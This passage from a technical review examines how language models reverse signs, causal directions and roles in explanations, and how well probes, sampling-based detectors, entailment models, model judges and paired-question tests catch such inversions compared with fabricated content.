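| Model's answers, before fine-tuning | 0.71 | 0.27 |
| Model's answers, after fine-tuning | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Probe trained on affirmative statements, before fine-tuning | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Probe trained on affirmative statements, after fine-tuning | 0.69 | 0.98 |

Before fine-tuning, Apertus leaned toward "True" more strongly for false statements than for true ones. Laubrock concludes that the model represented the truth but used that representation incorrectly when answering. But a negated statement is false exactly when its city and country belong together. A probe fitted to negated statements can therefore score 1.00 by using the association between city and country with its sign reversed, even if the model never applied the "not".

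The last two rows of the table suggest this is at least part of what happened. Before fine-tuning, a probe trained on affirmative statements ranked the negated ones backwards, which is what association would produce. After fine-tuning, it ranked them correctly. Fine-tuning may have taught these models to combine the fact with the negation, not just to express a combination they already had. Qwen3 8B and OLMo 3 7B didn't have this problem and judged the same statements perfectly before any fine-tuning.

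Stronger evidence that a model uses a sign comes from Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*. They gave Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini an assumption, such as "John did not visit PlaceA", and a claim, such as "John visited PlaceA". The models had to say whether the claim was true, false or undetermined. If each sentence has a polarity of +1 or −1, the answer should depend on

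m × p₁ × p₂,

where m is 1 if the sentences describe the same event and 0 if they don't. A product of +1 means true, −1 means false and 0 means undetermined. In the example, the product is 1 × (−1) × (+1) = −1, so the claim is false.

The researchers found a small part of the hidden state that corresponds to p₁ × p₂. When they replaced it with the same part from a prompt with the opposite product, the answer reversed in more than 99% of cases. Unlike Ding and Zhang's transplant, this replacement took place well before the last layer and left the rest of the state unchanged. Their controls can't fully rule out that the replaced part represents the decision between "true" and "false" rather than the comparison of signs. Both models answered most of these questions correctly, so the experiment is more useful for explaining correct signs than sign errors.

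### Probing an explanation that is already written

One can often recreate the hidden states behind a finished explanation by running the same model on the original prompt followed by the explanation. In an autoregressive model, the hidden state at each position depends only on the text up to that point, so this reproduces the states the model had while writing, apart from small rounding differences. It requires the full prompt and the model's weights. Claude Opus 4.6's weights are not public, so Fu could not have done this for the contract errors. Running a different model would show how that model processes the text, not how Opus 4.6 processed it while writing.

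Suppose a model has written that the condenser absorbs heat. A probe on the hidden state just before "absorbs" could show whether the information that a condenser releases heat was available when the model produced the verb. A truth probe at the end of the sentence could show whether the hidden state there resembles the states for false statements. If either probe contradicts the sentence, someone should check the claim against a source.

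Probes can detect errors in longer texts. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a probe on models' hidden states during written reasoning detected wrong solutions with an AUROC of 0.95. From the first step alone it reached 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a classifier given only the text. The models' stated confidence was almost as high for wrong solutions (4.55 out of 5) as for right ones (4.87). These figures are for errors in general, so the results for reversed relations could be quite different. The signal didn't help correct the errors. Four kinds of intervention failed, and copying hidden states from correct solutions into wrong ones made the output incoherent.

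Technical explanations often depend on several steps, and truth probes get worse as the number of steps grows. In tests by Poulis and colleagues, a probe trained on statements about two cities scored only 0.57 on statements that required counting over five. Probes trained on arithmetic with two operations stayed below 0.65 on arithmetic with three. A probe for inversions would need training examples with both signs, both directions and both orders of mention, so that none of these correlates with the right answer. It would also need testing on wordings that were not in its training examples.

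Even a well-trained probe can't supply a fact the model lacks. On Laubrock's statements about diverse facts, the probes' AUROC was between about 0.88 and 0.95, and most models' own answers were nearly as good. If a model learned in training that a drug raises blood pressure when the drug actually lowers it, its hidden states will probably represent the wrong sentence as true, so the probe won't detect the error.

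## Do methods that detect fabrication also detect inversion?

Detectors built for fabrication catch an inversion only if it shows the same signs. Many look for answers that change between attempts or for unsupported names or numbers, and a reversed relation between real things may show neither sign. In studies that report results by error type, the classes that include inversions are much harder to detect than invented content. But those classes also include other errors, and no published study seems to measure detection of inversions alone.

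### Asking the same question ten times

Semantic entropy measures how widely a model's sampled answers spread over different meanings. A program samples several answers to one question and groups them by meaning, putting two answers in the same group if each implies the other. If a share pᵢ of the answers falls in group i, then

semantic entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

A high value suggests that the model is guessing. The table gives the value for several sets of ten answers.

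| Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| Ten different invented dates | ln 10 = 2.30 |
| Five say a drug raises blood pressure, five say it lowers it | ln 2 = 0.69 |
| Nine reversed claims, one correct claim | 0.33 |
| Ten identical reversed claims | 0 |
| Ten identical correct claims | 0 |

With only two possible answers, the entropy can't exceed 0.69. A threshold of 1, which might work well for invented dates, would miss every inversion of this kind. A lower threshold for two-way questions would solve that problem, but no threshold can separate the last two rows. The grouping step can also fail if the program treats "raises" and "lowers" as paraphrases, in which case even an equal split scores 0.

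### Errors that repeat

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took a model's most likely answer to each question and sampled 15 more. They called a wrong answer self-consistent only if all 16 answers had the same meaning. They then tested four kinds of detector on trivia and science questions. The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions.

| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
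|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Model's own judgment of whether the answer is true | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Probe on hidden states, trained on the trivia questions | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| The same probe combined with one on a second model | 0.83 | 0.94 |

The result in the first row follows almost directly from the definition. An error that the model repeats every time has an entropy of 0, so it can tie with a correct answer but never rank above one, which keeps the AUROC at 0.5 or below. The other rows are more informative because the definition doesn't force those detectors to do badly. Even the probes did worse on self-consistent errors, which suggests that the hidden states for these errors are also more like those for correct answers.

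In nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly as the models grew, while other errors became much rarer. Sampling therefore misses a larger share of the errors that bigger models make.

A second model helps because different models rarely make the same mistakes. On the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues therefore gave the first model's answer to a second model and trained a probe on the second model's hidden states. When Qwen2.5-72B checked Qwen2.5-7B's science answers, the best combination gave no weight to the smaller model's hidden states.

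That advantage may be smaller for inversions, because two models that both get a sign wrong give the same wrong answer, whereas their wrong answers to a trivia question can differ. The 9.6% therefore probably underestimates how often models would share an inversion.

Whether an error counts as self-consistent also depends on the temperature, a setting that divides the logits before the model converts them into probabilities. Suppose the wrong word "raises" leads "lowers" by 2 logits. At a temperature of 1, the model writes "raises" 88% of the time, and 15 samples all agree on it about 15% of the time. At 0.5, the setting in this study, the lead doubles to 4 logits, and all 15 agree about 76% of the time. A higher temperature can therefore expose some inversions that look unanimous at a lower one, but it also makes correct answers less stable.

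### What reasoning does to wrong answers

Models that reason before answering make fewer errors, but their errors are more alike. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, each with reasoning mode on and off, so that nothing else about the model changed. Each version answered every problem eight times, on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge.

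If a model gives n wrong answers to a problem, and nₐ of them are the particular answer a, then the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers match is

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

For example, if six answers are wrong, and four of them agree while the other two match no other answer, C is 12/30, or 0.4. Reasoning raised the average C in all ten comparisons, with a median increase of 0.13. For the larger model on one set of mathematics problems, the average rose from 0.30 to 0.49. The pattern held when Althoubi compared only problems on which both versions made at least two errors. Meanwhile, the share of problems on which the model got fewer than half of its answers right fell from 37% to 14%.

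This finding applies only partly to inversions. On a question with two possible answers, C is always 1, because every wrong answer is the same. The more useful measure there is how often the correct answer still appears among the samples, but C excludes correct answers. The finding is more relevant to long derivations, where a reversed sign is one of many possible mistakes.

When reasoning was off, a high probability for the 8-billion-parameter model's final answer predicted that the answer was correct, but when reasoning was on, it predicted that the answer was wrong. An error detector that uses this probability could therefore rank answers backwards if it was set up for one mode and used in the other.

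### Probes that look for false names

Sampling is slow for long texts, and a long answer usually mixes true and false claims. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) trained probes that score each token while the model is writing. To label the training data, Claude Sonnet 4 searched the web for the entities in long answers (people, organisations, places, dates, quantities and citations) and marked each one as supported or unsupported.

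The probes beat semantic entropy on long answers. For Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87 on factual questions, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. A version that also made small changes to the model's weights reached 0.90. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the supported entities, this version caught 72% of the unsupported ones. The gap was wider on medical questions, which the probes had not seen in training, with 0.87 for the linear probe and 0.60 for semantic entropy.

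These results are for false entities, and the inverted claim "insulin raises blood glucose" doesn't contain any. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that many factual errors assert a false relation between real entities, and that in these cases "there is no single hallucinated entity to detect."

The training may even teach a probe to ignore such errors. It treats every token outside a marked entity as correct, although with a tenth of the weight. If Claude marked only "insulin" and "blood glucose" in that sentence, and found both supported, the probe would learn to give "raises" a low score. Claude sometimes marked a longer phrase when it couldn't attribute the error to one entity, as in a claim that the US Senate never ratified something because a particular senator opposed it. But half of the marked phrases had five tokens or fewer, and about 90% had 13 or fewer, so such cases were probably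 a minority.

The probes also appear to respond to more than false entities. The linear probe, which had no training on mathematics, detected wrong solutions to mathematics problems with an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.79 for semantic entropy. Some of those solutions may have contained sign errors, but the study doesn't break them down by type. A direct test would compare the probe's scores at the verb in minimal pairs, such as the insulin sentence with "raises" and with "lowers".

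Probes trained on one model also worked on text from others, with an AUROC typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. A probe on an open model could therefore check an explanation by a closed one such as Claude Opus 4.6, though this requires running the text through a second model.

### Where taxonomies put a reversed relation

We can only tell whether a detector misses inversions if they are a separate class in its test results, and most taxonomies of hallucination don't have such a class.

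*HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) sorts errors into 11 classes, one of which is "fabricated entity". It puts errors in the order of causes and effects under a separate class, "factual inference error", which also covers omitted details and confusion between people, events or periods. But its annotation rules require a factual inference error to involve more than one basic fact, so a single reversed claim such as "insulin raises blood glucose" would be a "factual recall error", along with wrong names and dates.

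The class can also depend on the surrounding text. The reversed sentence contradicts the input if a source in the prompt states that insulin lowers blood glucose, and it contradicts the output if the answer has already stated this. The same mistake can therefore fall into any of four classes.

Other schemes classify errors differently. *Mycelium* (2026), which compares many of them, describes one benchmark with separate classes for entity, relation and invented errors, and another that separates conflicts with the source from baseless additions. *C-FAITH* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a Chinese benchmark that measures how often models err, distinguishes relation errors from fabrication. But it counts a wrong statement about an object's function as an attribute error, so a role swap between an evaporator and a condenser would not count as a relation error.

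Even when relation errors have their own class, people can disagree about which errors belong in it. "The condenser absorbs heat" can be corrected by replacing "condenser" with "evaporator", which suggests an entity error, or by replacing "absorbs" with "releases", which suggests a relation error. *FRED* (2025) reports a detector whose precision was lower than its recall for entity errors but higher than its recall for relation errors, and suggests that the unclear boundary between the two classes may be the reason.

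### Detection rates by type

Two studies report separate detection rates for invented content and for the kinds of error that include inversions. Xu, Hu and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model to find and classify errors. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) tests a detector that marks the unsupported parts of answers and summaries based on a source. "Evident" errors are explicit and "subtle" ones are more implicit.

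| Study | Class of error | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Xu, Hu and colleagues | Fabricated entity | 74.3% |
| Xu, Hu and colleagues | Contradiction with the input | 63.3% |
| Xu, Hu and colleagues | Factual recall error | 31.8% |
| Xu, Hu and colleagues | Factual inference error | 16.7% |
| *Hallucination Span Detection* | Baseless content, evident / subtle | 75.8% / 82.9% |
| *Hallucination Span Detection* | Conflict with the source, evident / subtle | 15.8% / 18.3% |

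The gaps are large, but neither study isolates reversed relations. In the first study, recall measures whether the detector chose the right class, so an inference error it flagged as a recall error counts as a miss. The 16.7% is also only 9 of 54 errors, which GPT-4o inserted on purpose. Still, the detector often labelled both kinds of factual error as "no hallucination", so confusion between classes doesn't explain the whole gap.

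Xu, Hu and colleagues blame a lack of background knowledge, and one of their experiments supports this explanation. When they gave the detector a relevant paragraph from Wikipedia, its F1 score rose from 27% to 52% for inference errors and from 81% to 98% for fabricated entities, but only from 36% to 38% for recall errors. If a single reversed fact counts as a recall error, as the annotation rules imply, this kind of retrieval may do little to help detect it.

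In the second study, conflicts include wrong names and numbers as well as reversed relations. They made up only about 17% of the erroneous text. If the training data had a similar mix, the detector had far fewer training examples of conflicts than of baseless content.

The two studies also had different results for conflicts with a source. The first detector caught nearly two-thirds of contradictions with the input, while the second caught less than a fifth of conflicts. The first detector's task may have been easier because the errors were deliberately inserted and it had about 5,000 training examples for each class of conflict with the input. The second detector's low score therefore may not reflect a general limit.

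*Halluverse-M^3* (2026) finds a similar order of difficulty in several languages. Models detected false entities most easily, had more trouble with false relations, and had the most trouble with errors that affected a whole sentence.

*What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (Yeats, Buckheit et al., 2025) tested three detection statistics based on the geometry of hidden states in Llama 3.1 8B. One identified incoherent answers perfectly, but the other two ranked incoherent answers as better than correct ones, with AUROCs of 0.03 and 0.08. The factual errors in the study were all wrong numbers, so it can't show how any of the statistics respond to a reversed relation.

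### Matching the detector to the cause

Two papers from 2026 argue that the best detector depends on why a model made an error. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) re-tested 14 methods for detecting or correcting errors. They divided confident wrong answers by whether the model ever answered correctly when they changed the wording, instructions or sampling settings. They call the error a "semantic illusion" if it did and a "confabulation" if it never did. Confabulation, as they define it, includes any persistent error, so an inversion could belong to either class.

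In tests of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on factual questions, 62% of the wrong answers were recoverable, meaning that the right answer appeared in at least one sample. Another 36% were persistent, meaning that the right answer never appeared, and in the remaining 2% the model expressed uncertainty. Methods based on uncertainty corrected 29.5% of the recoverable errors they detected, but only 3.9% of the persistent ones. These two rates are averages over a few methods that varied widely. Comparing samples corrected recoverable errors best, while signals from hidden states detected persistent errors better than recoverable ones.

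Offering the model "I don't know" as an answer reduced the share of persistent confident errors from 36% to 4%, mostly because the model then expressed uncertainty. Detectors based on uncertainty missed half of the remaining errors. Offering this option might turn some inversions into omissions, but it wouldn't help when the model has firmly learned the wrong direction.

Persistence in this sense differs from self-consistency, because Tan and colleagues repeat one prompt, while Kim and colleagues also change its wording. A model can get "What does the condenser do?" wrong and "Which part releases heat?" right, so asking both what a part does and which part has a given function could expose inversions that resampling would miss.

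*When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four causes of error. The table pairs each cause with a hypothetical inversion and the detectors the paper recommends.

| Cause | Possible inversion | Recommended detector |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | The model guesses whether a drug raises or lowers blood pressure | Sampling or hidden states |
| Wrong knowledge | The model has learned that the drug raises it, when the drug lowers it | Comparison with a reliable source |
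| Distracting association | A familiar effect outweighs the one stated in the prompt | Removing phrases from the prompt |
| Unstable reasoning | A minus sign appears in some attempts and not in others | Sampling or hidden states |

All four causes can produce a wrong date as well as a wrong direction. So for detectors that don't depend on finding a false entity, an error's cause may matter more than whether it is a fabrication or an inversion.

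The third cause explains why a model can give a wrong answer about a fact it has learned. One question was which musician, Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart, recorded for Warner Bros. Records and was *not* associated with the All-Stars. Clapton was associated with the All-Stars, so the answer is Stewart, but the model chose Clapton. Tong and colleagues suggest that a strong association between Clapton and the record label outweighed the "not".

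The detector removes the phrase that most influences the answer, then tests how the remaining phrases affect the model's preference. In the example, once the record label is removed, the clue about the All-Stars should shift the model's answer to Stewart. When the original answer is correct, removing the most influential phrase tends to leave the model without a clear preference instead.

On questions about scientists where tests had shown that Llama 3.1 8B knew the facts, this method had an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.52 for semantic entropy. On school mathematics it scored 0.75, below the 0.79 of SelfCheckGPT, another method that compares samples. Combining it with other signals raised the mathematics score to 0.82. A combination is also more realistic, because a reader checking a new explanation usually doesn't know the cause of an error, whereas Tong and colleagues identified the causes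 afterwards by separately testing what the model knew.

### How many inversions are self-consistent?

Self-consistent errors and inversions only partly overlap. A model that invents the same date 15 times in a row makes a self-consistent error that isn't an inversion, while a model that alternates between "raises" and "lowers" makes inversions that aren't self-consistent. No published study seems to count how many inversions are self-consistent, so the AUROC of 0.46 doesn't show how well semantic entropy detects inversions in general.

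Some sign errors are probably very stable. Phi-4's wrong signs in determinants had such large leads over the correct ones that sampling the sign again after the same text would almost never correct them. Sampling a new solution might correct them, because the text before the sign would differ. Other models' wrong signs had smaller leads, and one with a lead of 2 logits would change in about one in eight samples.

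The closest evidence on causal direction comes from Kumar and colleagues, who found that the models they tested were usually confident when they accepted a reversed link. But a model won't necessarily repeat an answer it is confident in. Among the other measures of confidence in the study, the probability of the chosen "Yes" or "No" was often close to 100% whether the answer was right or wrong. Agreement between prompts and agreement between models did better on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

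The same data could partly answer the question, because Kumar and colleagues asked about every pair with five kinds of prompt. Researchers could count how many reversed links a model accepted under all five. Some of the prompts added definitions or worked examples, so this count would measure whether errors persist across prompts more than whether a model repeats a single answer. To measure self-consistency, researchers would need to sample each confirmed inversion and each fabrication from the same model many times, then compare the shares that never change.

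Reversed directions can also survive retraining. *Evidence-Type Competition* (2026) trained small models on artificial worlds with known causal directions. When a 25-million-parameter model was retrained from a different random starting point, 15 of 19 reversed worlds came out reversed again. In a 1-billion-parameter model, 11 of the 19 were no longer reversed, but 8 others were. A second copy of the same kind of model may therefore be a poor check on direction. Tan and colleagues likewise got their best results with a larger checking model from a different family.

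## Which checks can tell a statement from its reverse?

A check can catch an inversion only if it gives different results for a statement and its reverse. Comparisons of words or topics often give the same result for both, and so did the entailment models of 2018. On one small benchmark, three general-purpose models accepted about half of the reversed links between events but none of the invented details. Asking a model a question both ways exposes contradictions, but detecting an answer that is consistently backwards requires evidence from outside the model.

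### Shared words and shared topics

The simplest automatic check counts the words a claim shares with a trusted source. A program can turn the claim and a source sentence, such as "insulin lowers blood glucose", into lists of word counts and compare the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the counts are identical and 0 when no word is shared.

| Claim | True? | Similarity to the source |
|---|---|---|
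| Blood glucose lowers insulin | no | 1.00 |
| Insulin raises blood glucose | no | 0.75 |
| This hormone reduces blood sugar | yes | 0.22 |

Both false claims score higher than the true paraphrase. Searching for sources has the same weakness, because a claim and its reverse contain the same terms and retrieve largely the same documents. A document that mentions insulin, blood glucose and lowering may not support a claim about them, so someone has to read it to check which one lowers the other.

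Embeddings are lists of numbers that a trained model produces to represent a text's meaning. They handle paraphrases better but can still miss a reversal. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences about grant funding that differ by two words. Their embeddings have a similarity of 0.96, which rises to 0.98 when one sentence is negated. This is a single example, but Denning and colleagues' results for reversed roles support the same conclusion.

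### Role-swap tests of entailment models

An entailment model reads two sentences and decides whether, given the first, the second must be true (entailment), must be false (contradiction) or could be either (neutral). Such a model could in principle check a claim against a source. *Analyzing Compositionality-Sensitivity of NLI Models* (Nie, Wang and Bansal, 2018) swapped the subject and object in each of 971 sentences and tested seven leading models of the time on whether the swapped version followed from the original. The models labelled 85% to 99.7% of the pairs as entailment, while people gave that label to 2% of a sample of 100 pairs.

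The same models scored 85% to 88% on the standard test, which rarely depended on word order. When Nie and colleagues trained one of the best models, ESIM, on sentences with their words shuffled, its score on this test fell by only 1.4 points.

Sanchez Carmona, Mitchell and Riedel (2018), in *Behavior Analysis of NLI Models*, found that a model can wrongly treat a one-way inference as reversible. Children on a footbridge are on a bridge, but children on a bridge are not necessarily on a footbridge. The ESIM model correctly labelled 90% of the original sentence pairs of this kind, but only 32% of the pairs whose correct label changed when the two words were swapped.

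Mitra, Shrivastava and Baral (2019), in *Understanding Roles and Entities*, report that ESIM was 96% confident that "Kendall lent Peyton a bicycle" entails "Peyton lent Kendall a bicycle". Adding about 10,000 examples from their role-swap dataset to its training data raised its accuracy on new examples from that dataset from 54% to 87%. The accuracy of BERT, a newer model, rose from 21% to 72%. The starting scores are hard to interpret, because the test also contained pairs of identical sentences, for which "entailment" is correct.

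Nie and colleagues expected the label "contradiction" in their swap test, while Mitra and colleagues expected "neutral" in theirs, since Peyton may have lent Kendall a bicycle on another occasion. The difference hardly matters when checking an explanation, because under either label the source doesn't support the claim.

Training ESIM on swaps raised its accuracy on Nie and colleagues' swapped sentences from 2% to 99%, but its accuracy on a second test, which moved an adjective from one noun to another, rose only from 5% to 6.5%.

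A checker's sensitivity to order can also depend on chance. In *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021) trained BERT models to recognise paraphrases and gave them 500 pairs that tested the order of names in one-way relations. One small BERT model got every pair right, while larger ones, trained from five random starting points, got 71% wrong on average. Individual models tended to pass or fail nearly all the cases in a test, so a good result for one checker may not hold for another trained from a different starting point.

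### Current fact-checkers and model judges

General-purpose models now do much of this checking. *InFi-Check* (Bai, Si and colleagues, 2026) tested them on news and encyclopedia articles, each paired with a summary that was either correct or contained one inserted error. One type of error reversed a causal or temporal link between two events without changing the events themselves. Another added details that the article didn't contain. The models had to name the type of error or declare the summary correct.

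| Checker | Reversed links passed as correct | Invented details passed as correct | Correct summaries wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18 of 30 | 0 of 38 | 20 of 251 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15 of 29 | 0 of 37 | 12 of 249 |
| o3 | 11 of 28 | 0 of 33 | 30 of 250 |
| InFi-Checker (Llama) | 1 of 30 | 0 of 38 | 25 of 250 |
| InFi-Checker (Qwen) | 1 of 30 | 0 of 38 | 30 of 252 |

The totals differ slightly, presumably because some answers didn't follow the required format. GPT-4o flagged 12 of the reversals but labelled every one as another kind of error. With only 30 cases, its true miss rate could be from about 42% to 75%, but the contrast with invented details is still very large. The study comes closer to measuring the detection of inversions alone than studies that use broader error classes. It doesn't cover signs or the functions of components, and it included none of the leading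 models of late 2026.

Bai and colleagues trained the two InFi-Checkers, both 8-billion-parameter models, on 15,660 examples made in the same way as the test. The checkers correctly named 77% to 80% of the reversed links when a different model, DeepSeek-V3.2, had written the errors. But on FRANK, a collection of real mistakes by older summarising programs, they named only 15% to 17% of the errors in this class, and DeepSeek-V3.2 named 7%. The FRANK scores are somewhat too low, because some summaries contain several errors and a checker usually names one. Even so, the drop is too large for results on inserted reversals to substitute for results on real ones.

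*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) reports that current models have some ability to detect false statements but only a limited ability to mark the wrong words and correct them.

Giving a judge the right answer helps only if the judge uses it. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced the reference answers with wrong ones and asked models to grade against them. Accuracy fell substantially for every judge, including GPT-4o, because the judges often didn't follow the reference. Ignoring a false reference is sometimes sensible, but the same habit would do harm if a judge had learned that a drug raises blood pressure and the reference correctly stated that the drug lowers it.

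### Asking the question both ways

In a paired test, the model answers "Is A south of B?" in one conversation and "Is B south of A?" in another. If A is south of B, there are four possible outcomes.

| A south of B? | B south of A? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Both right |
| Yes | Yes | Contradiction |
| No | No | Contradiction |
| No | Yes | Consistent but backwards |

Someone who guesses yes or no gets half of the questions right, but gets both a question and its opposite right only a quarter of the time. *RelCheck* (2026) reports that an image-reading model answered 50% of yes-or-no questions about the positions of objects correctly, but never got both opposite questions right for the same image. A model that always gave the same answer to both questions would get exactly these scores.

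*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of this kind, with 4,834 pairs of questions about places, dates, ages and lengths. Each model reasoned in writing and answered every question ten times. One pair compared the Ajay River in India with Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. In a longer run of 200 trials per question, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered "No" 198 times when asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, typically reasoning that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. When asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it wrongly answered "No" 126 times, often arguing that "south of" has no useful meaning for places on different continents.

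Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions only if the contradiction was systematic. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points, and its answers to that type of question had to lean overall toward whichever of "Yes" or "No" was the wrong answer.

| Model | Pairs with systematic contradictions |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
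| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.09% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 0.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.37% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, long reasoning | 0.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, short reasoning | 0.04% |

These models are all older than the leading ones of late 2026. The questions were also deliberately about obscure things, so the rates may be higher than in everyday use. But the strict criteria leave out occasional contradictions.

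Answers to ambiguous questions can also look like contradictions. Earlier versions of the study, with less filtering, gave rates between 3.2% and 19.6%. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2% of the remaining pairs are still ambiguous. This is more than the total rate for the best models, so some of the few contradictions found in those models may not be real errors.

Comparing the two justifications often shows what changed. In the typical model, about half of the contradictory pairs differed only in their facts, such as two different release dates for the same film. In another 18%, the model kept its facts and changed its argument. A reader who saw only one of the two answers could find its justification convincing. Allowing the models to answer "N/A" lowered GPT-4o mini's rate of contradictory pairs only to 12.8% and slightly raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

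Paired questions need more care when the relation is causal, because "Yes" to both is correct in a feedback loop.

### When both answers are backwards

A model that has learned a relation the wrong way round answers "No" to a question and "Yes" to its reverse when the correct answers are "Yes" and "No", so it passes any test of consistency. Arcuschin and colleagues measure the difference in accuracy between the two questions, which can't detect this error either. If a model gets both questions wrong every time, its accuracy is 0% on each and the difference is zero.

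Suppose a model gets both questions right in 80 of 100 pairs, contradicts itself in 10 and is consistently backwards in the other 10. A consistency check flags the 10 contradictions and passes the other 90 pairs, including the 10 that are backwards. Semantic entropy also misses consistently backwards answers.

Asking "Is A south of B?" and "Is B south of A?" as well as "Is A north of B?" and "Is B north of A?" can expose some reversals. "Is A south of B?" should get the same answer as "Is B north of A?" and the opposite answer to "Is A north of B?" If a model mishandles only the word "south", the four answers will contradict each other. If it has the wrong location for A, all four can be consistent but wrong. More rewording won't reveal that error, so someone has to look up the location.

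### Checks outside the model

Calculations are the easiest case. To check an integral, one can differentiate the answer and see whether the original function comes back. For x cos x, the correct answer is x sin x + cos x, whose derivative is

sin x + x cos x − sin x = x cos x.

The version with the wrong sign, x sin x − cos x, gives

sin x + x cos x + sin x = x cos x + 2 sin x,

which is not the original function. An algebra program should do the differentiation, because a model could make a matching sign error on the way back.

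Limiting cases work for many formulas in physics. Suppose two masses, m₁ and m₂, hang from a rope over a frictionless pulley. The downward acceleration of m₁ is

a = g (m₁ − m₂) / (m₁ + m₂).

When two masses hang from a string over a light, frictionless pulley, the downward acceleration of m₁ is a = g(m₁ − m₂)/(m₁ + m₂). Setting m₂ to zero can reveal a reversed sign. In that case m₁ should fall freely, with a = g, but a model that writes m₂ − m₁ on top gets −g, which would mean m₁ accelerates upwards. Setting the masses equal misses this error because both versions give the correct answer, zero. It would catch a different error, writing m₁ + m₂ on top, which gives g.

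Checking units cannot reveal a sign error, because multiplying by −1 never changes the units. In the pulley example, g and −g are both accelerations. It can reveal some upside-down ratios, though. If a model writes that travel time is speed divided by distance, the result comes out in "per second" instead of seconds.

Running code settles many other cases. Qwen-2.5-72B gave 323 for a determinant that a short program correctly computes as 83. Code can also test the direction of a dependency. If an application stops working without a library, but the library still works without the application, the application depends on the library. The program has to actually run, since models sometimes invent output for software they haven't run. A program can also repeat the model's mistake. If the model writes the wrong sign convention for work done on a gas into the code, the result will have the wrong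 sign.

Many explanations contain nothing to compute, and for these the best check is a reference graph that records a source, a target and a sign for every relation. If the graph contains "drug X inhibits enzyme Y", a program can label a claim about X and Y as correct, a sign error, a direction error or both. If the graph doesn't contain the pair, the claim may be a fabrication, or the graph may be incomplete. The program has to convert inverse wordings before comparing, so that "Y is inhibited by X" counts as correct. It also has to look for links in both orders, because a feedback loop has links in both directions.

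A reader can check a claim that skips a step by multiplying the signs along the causal path. If X inhibits Y, and Y lowers the level of Z, then X should raise the level of Z, because the product of two negatives is positive. When two paths from X to Z have opposite signs, the signs alone don't determine the net effect.

The weak point is usually converting sentences into graph entries. A language model often does this, and it can reverse a relation while copying it. Testing the conversion on sentences with known answers and their reversed versions is a sensible precaution before trusting it on new text.

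### Scoring reversed and missing relations separately

A grader who has this comparison still has to report it usefully. Suppose the reference contains 100 relations and three models explain the same system.

| Model | Correct | Reversed | Omitted | Accuracy | Share of stated relations that are reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 10 | 30 | 60% | 14% |
| B | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% | 40% |
| C | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60% | 0% |

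All three models have the same accuracy. But 10 of the 70 relations model A states are backwards, so a reader who relies on one of them has a 14% chance of being misled. The chance is 40% for model B and zero for model C. This difference matters when grading causal graphs built from published papers, where models missed most links but reversed few of those they found.

The share of reversed relations shouldn't be reported alone, because a model can lower it by leaving out difficult relations. The share is also uncertain, because with 10 reversals in 70 statements, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 24%. Invented relations need their own column, or the score will mix them with reversals.

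Such a test should also have as many decreases as increases among its correct answers. Otherwise a model can score well by always giving the more common sign, as it could on the curated heart network. Directions should be balanced too, because if the cause always comes first in the question, a model that always chooses the first item scores 100%. Including every question in both orders, as Arcuschin and colleagues did, prevents this.

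The error rate on a balanced test, which has as many increases as decreases, can differ from the rate in ordinary text. Suppose a model gets 95% of increases right but only 70% of decreases. Its error rate would be 17.5% on the balanced test, but 7.5% in ordinary text where nine relations in ten are increases. If graders report accuracy separately for each sign and direction, readers can work out the error rate for their own material.

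## Can training reduce inversions, and is it the same training that reduces fabrication?

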